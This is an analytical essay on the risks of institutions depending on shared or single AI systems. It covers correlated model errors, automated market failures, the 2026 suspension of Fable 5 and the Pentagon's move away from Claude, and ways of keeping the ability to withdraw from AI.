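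Ten agencies make the same number of mistakes on average whether they share one model or use ten unrelated systems. Sharing a model makes it less common for at least one agency to be wrong, which would happen on 9.6% of such claims with unrelated systems. But disagreement helps people find mistakes. If one agency refuses a widow, her lawyer can point out that the other nine would pay her, whereas a refusal by all ten looks like the correct reading of the law.

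Sharing a system can do harm even when the system is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two employers choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Suppose there are three candidates and one is outstanding. An employer's own panel ranks her first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%. An algorithm that both employers can buy ranks her first 65% of the time, second 15% and last 20%.

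Each employer has a better chance of hiring her with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. But if both use it, they share one ranking, and one of them hires her only when she is in the top two, which happens 80% of the time. With separate panels, the first employer hires her 55% of the time. When it doesn't, the second employer's panel judges the two remaining candidates independently and prefers her 67.5% of the time, so one of the two employers hires her about 85% of the time. Neither employer could discover this loss by testing the algorithm on its own candidates.

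Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since defended shared algorithms against some criticisms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They accept that several independent judgments can be better than one, but reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

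This defence works less well where places are not limited. Banks do not have a fixed number of current accounts, so if every bank's fraud model rejects the same honest customer, she goes without an account and nobody else gains one. Hedden and Raghavan also make an argument that applies more widely, suggesting that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm produces all the outcomes. An auditor who found the error about widows could have the supplier correct it at all ten agencies at once, but ten separate models would need ten audits.

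### Different models with the same mistakes

Buying from ten suppliers instead would give the agencies less protection than the calculation for unrelated errors suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

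Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If the firms' preferences were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the agreement between models was not necessarily all error.

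These comparisons of pairs can still understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those 17 problems. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

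A few shared blind spots are enough to remove most of the benefit of using many systems. If half of each agency's 1% error rate comes from claims that all ten systems get wrong, they will all fail together on one claim in 200, however unrelated their other mistakes are. Buyers can reduce this overlap by measuring it and choosing systems that share fewer failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs, but that some pairs of models shared far fewer failures than others.

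Correlated decisions do not always last. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents made extremely similar choices on the first day. Whether their choices stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. A carrier that everyone chooses fills up or raises its prices. When ten agencies all refuse widows, there is no comparable feedback to make their decisions diverge.

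Organisations with different models can also share a cloud provider, a data source or an update channel. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), warns that one compromised component could expose otherwise unconnected organisations. An ordinary software failure has already had large effects. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many by hand. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

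That is well above Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for a bounded loss of control. Yet CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the affected systems were working again within six days. The failure was widespread, but technicians knew what had caused it and how to undo it.

### How quickly losses can grow

Two failures in financial markets were much faster. Neither involved a learned system, so they are evidence about speed and not about opacity.

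In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a program was used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US regulators, it was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

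The exchange's computers then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise. Meanwhile, some shares had sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before.

Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, had no such automatic halt. On 1 August 2012 it started using new trading software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. Orders sent to that server activated an old function that kept buying and selling because it did not track whether the orders had already been filled. The firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked,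 which made it worse. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the trading and lost more than $460 million.

Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the following year. The wider market kept operating. Recovery was possible in both cases because exchanges had a record of every trade, and people could tell roughly what the shares were worth without relying on the software. Other firms could also trade while Knight could not.

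The benefits agency's model costs claimants about $230 a minute, so it would take almost four years to match the losses Knight's software caused in one morning. But Knight could hardly overlook its losses, while the agency might never count those of its claimants. An automatic halt can stop a failure that happens too fast for people to react, but it does little about a slow one unless someone has chosen the right quantity to measure.

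### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and did so that day. The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws found using this method were minor and that other public models could find them too.

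The effects spread to other companies immediately. Vercel, which gives developers access to many AI models through one service, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and said it did not know whether the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved.

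This is good evidence that a government can switch off a model that runs on its supplier's computers, even one that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A model that people have downloaded would be much harder to recall. But we can learn little about deep dependence from this case, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working.

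The June suspension would have been much worse for an institution with no substitute. The benefits agency receives about 4,500 claims each working day, and its 20 reviewers can decide 200 a day from scratch. Over the 12 weekdays of the suspension, they would have fallen about 52,000 claims behind. The model could clear that backlog in an afternoon once it returned, but some claimants would have gone without rent money in the meantime.

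The agency might also have got back a different product. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions, and some routine coding tasks, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested Fable 5 on such tasks before the suspension would have had to test it again.

### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon

The Pentagon was far more dependent on Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on the right to use the software for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's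 products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its military work to another provider.

The US-Israeli war on Iran began the next day, and the Maven targeting system reportedly still ran Claude. In March, users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*, 2026). Air Force Times reported that some military users were stalling, while others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended. One contractor thought that recertifying systems could take months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer.

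The users' warning proved too pessimistic. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and Maven had moved "months ago". In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change had taken a little over seven months.

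Michael was a party to the dispute and had reason to present the change as a success. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, but these impressions don't measure how often the models make mistakes. If the new models share many of Claude's mistakes, changing suppliers has corrected fewer mistakes than it seems. Still, Michael acknowledged that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and the department now uses several.

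This is the strongest evidence so far that a large institution can replace an AI supplier it relies on heavily, even during a war. Nobody tested whether the institution could do without AI. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The Pentagon may therefore have become less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on AI.

The dispute also complicates the idea that an institution keeps control if it can change suppliers. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". By Chin and colleagues' definition, a customer whose only supplier can forbid certain uses has lost some of its ability to set goals. But those limits might protect the public from the customer, and a customer with several suppliers can choose the one that sets the fewest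 limits.

### What makes reliance hard to undo

The Pentagon had money, several willing suppliers and six months' notice, but many institutions would have none of these. The table lists the main obstacles to giving up a system and what an institution could do about them in advance.

| Obstacle | How it would affect the benefits agency | What would make withdrawal easier |
|---|---|---|
| Lost staff | Only 20 of the 455 people who decided claims remain | Paying enough people to go on deciding real claims by hand |
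| Lost records of how people did the work | The caseworkers' manual is ten years out of date, and nobody wrote down how to treat unusual claims | Keeping the manual current and recording reasons for a sample of decisions |
| One supplier | The agency's software works only with that supplier's model | A second model tested on the agency's own claims, and a contract that guarantees notice, access to data and help with a handover |
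| Rivals that keep using AI | The agency has no rivals, but its budget assumes the savings | Rules that apply to every competitor, or money set aside for the change |

A second model is the quickest remedy when a supplier fails or a government bans its product. It does not help if the agency wants to stop using learned systems, or if both models refuse the same people. In those cases, the agency needs caseworkers. If it had kept 115 instead of 20, and each could train three newcomers a year, it would have 460 after one year rather than after more than two. The extra 95 would cost $5.7 million a year, about a quarter of what the agency saves by using the model. These caseworkers could also do the blind checks that test the model's accuracy.

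A manual fallback that exists only in a contingency plan may not work. The agency could find out by switching the model off for a day every few months, deciding as many claims as possible by hand, and measuring speed and accuracy. If 20 reviewers decided only 120 claims instead of the expected 200, managers would learn of the shortfall while the model was still available. Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators of critical infrastructure also keep rollback paths so they can return to an earlier state.

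Competition from rivals is the hardest obstacle to reversing reliance on AI for a single institution to remove, because even if its staff keep the skills to work without AI, it could fall behind by going back to them. The Pentagon's choice to replace Claude with other models fits Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that armies cannot safely give up AI, but its officials also liked using it, which could help explain the choice.

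### Signs that dependence is becoming irreversible

An institution can stop relying on an AI system, even if withdrawal is long and expensive, as long as it can restore an acceptable service before the people who depend on it suffer more than they can bear. Suppose claimants can wait only a month for their money, but the agency needs two years to rebuild its staff. It cannot simply switch the model off, but provisional payments could support claimants while it rebuilds. If parliament couldn't afford those payments, and every available substitute made the same serious errors, the agency would have no good way to stop using the model.

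Repeated drills would give the earliest warning that an institution is losing the ability to withdraw. The time needed to restore manual service might rise from six months to two years and then to five, even if the model had never failed. It would be more worrying if extra spending on training no longer shortened that time because nobody left could teach the work. Across a whole economy, researchers could track what happens after governments order institutions to remove a system. If a growing share of these orders ended in exemptions and extensions, even though officials were as determined as before, that would suggest that dependence is growing.

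The clearest evidence that reliance cannot be reversed would be an institution that knows a system is doing serious harm, has the authority and money to remove it, and tries but fails. An institution that keeps using a harmful system may simply be unwilling to stop, since the Post Office and the Australian government could have stopped much sooner than they did. Investigators could tell an unwilling institution from an incapable one by looking at what happens when a court orders it to stop.
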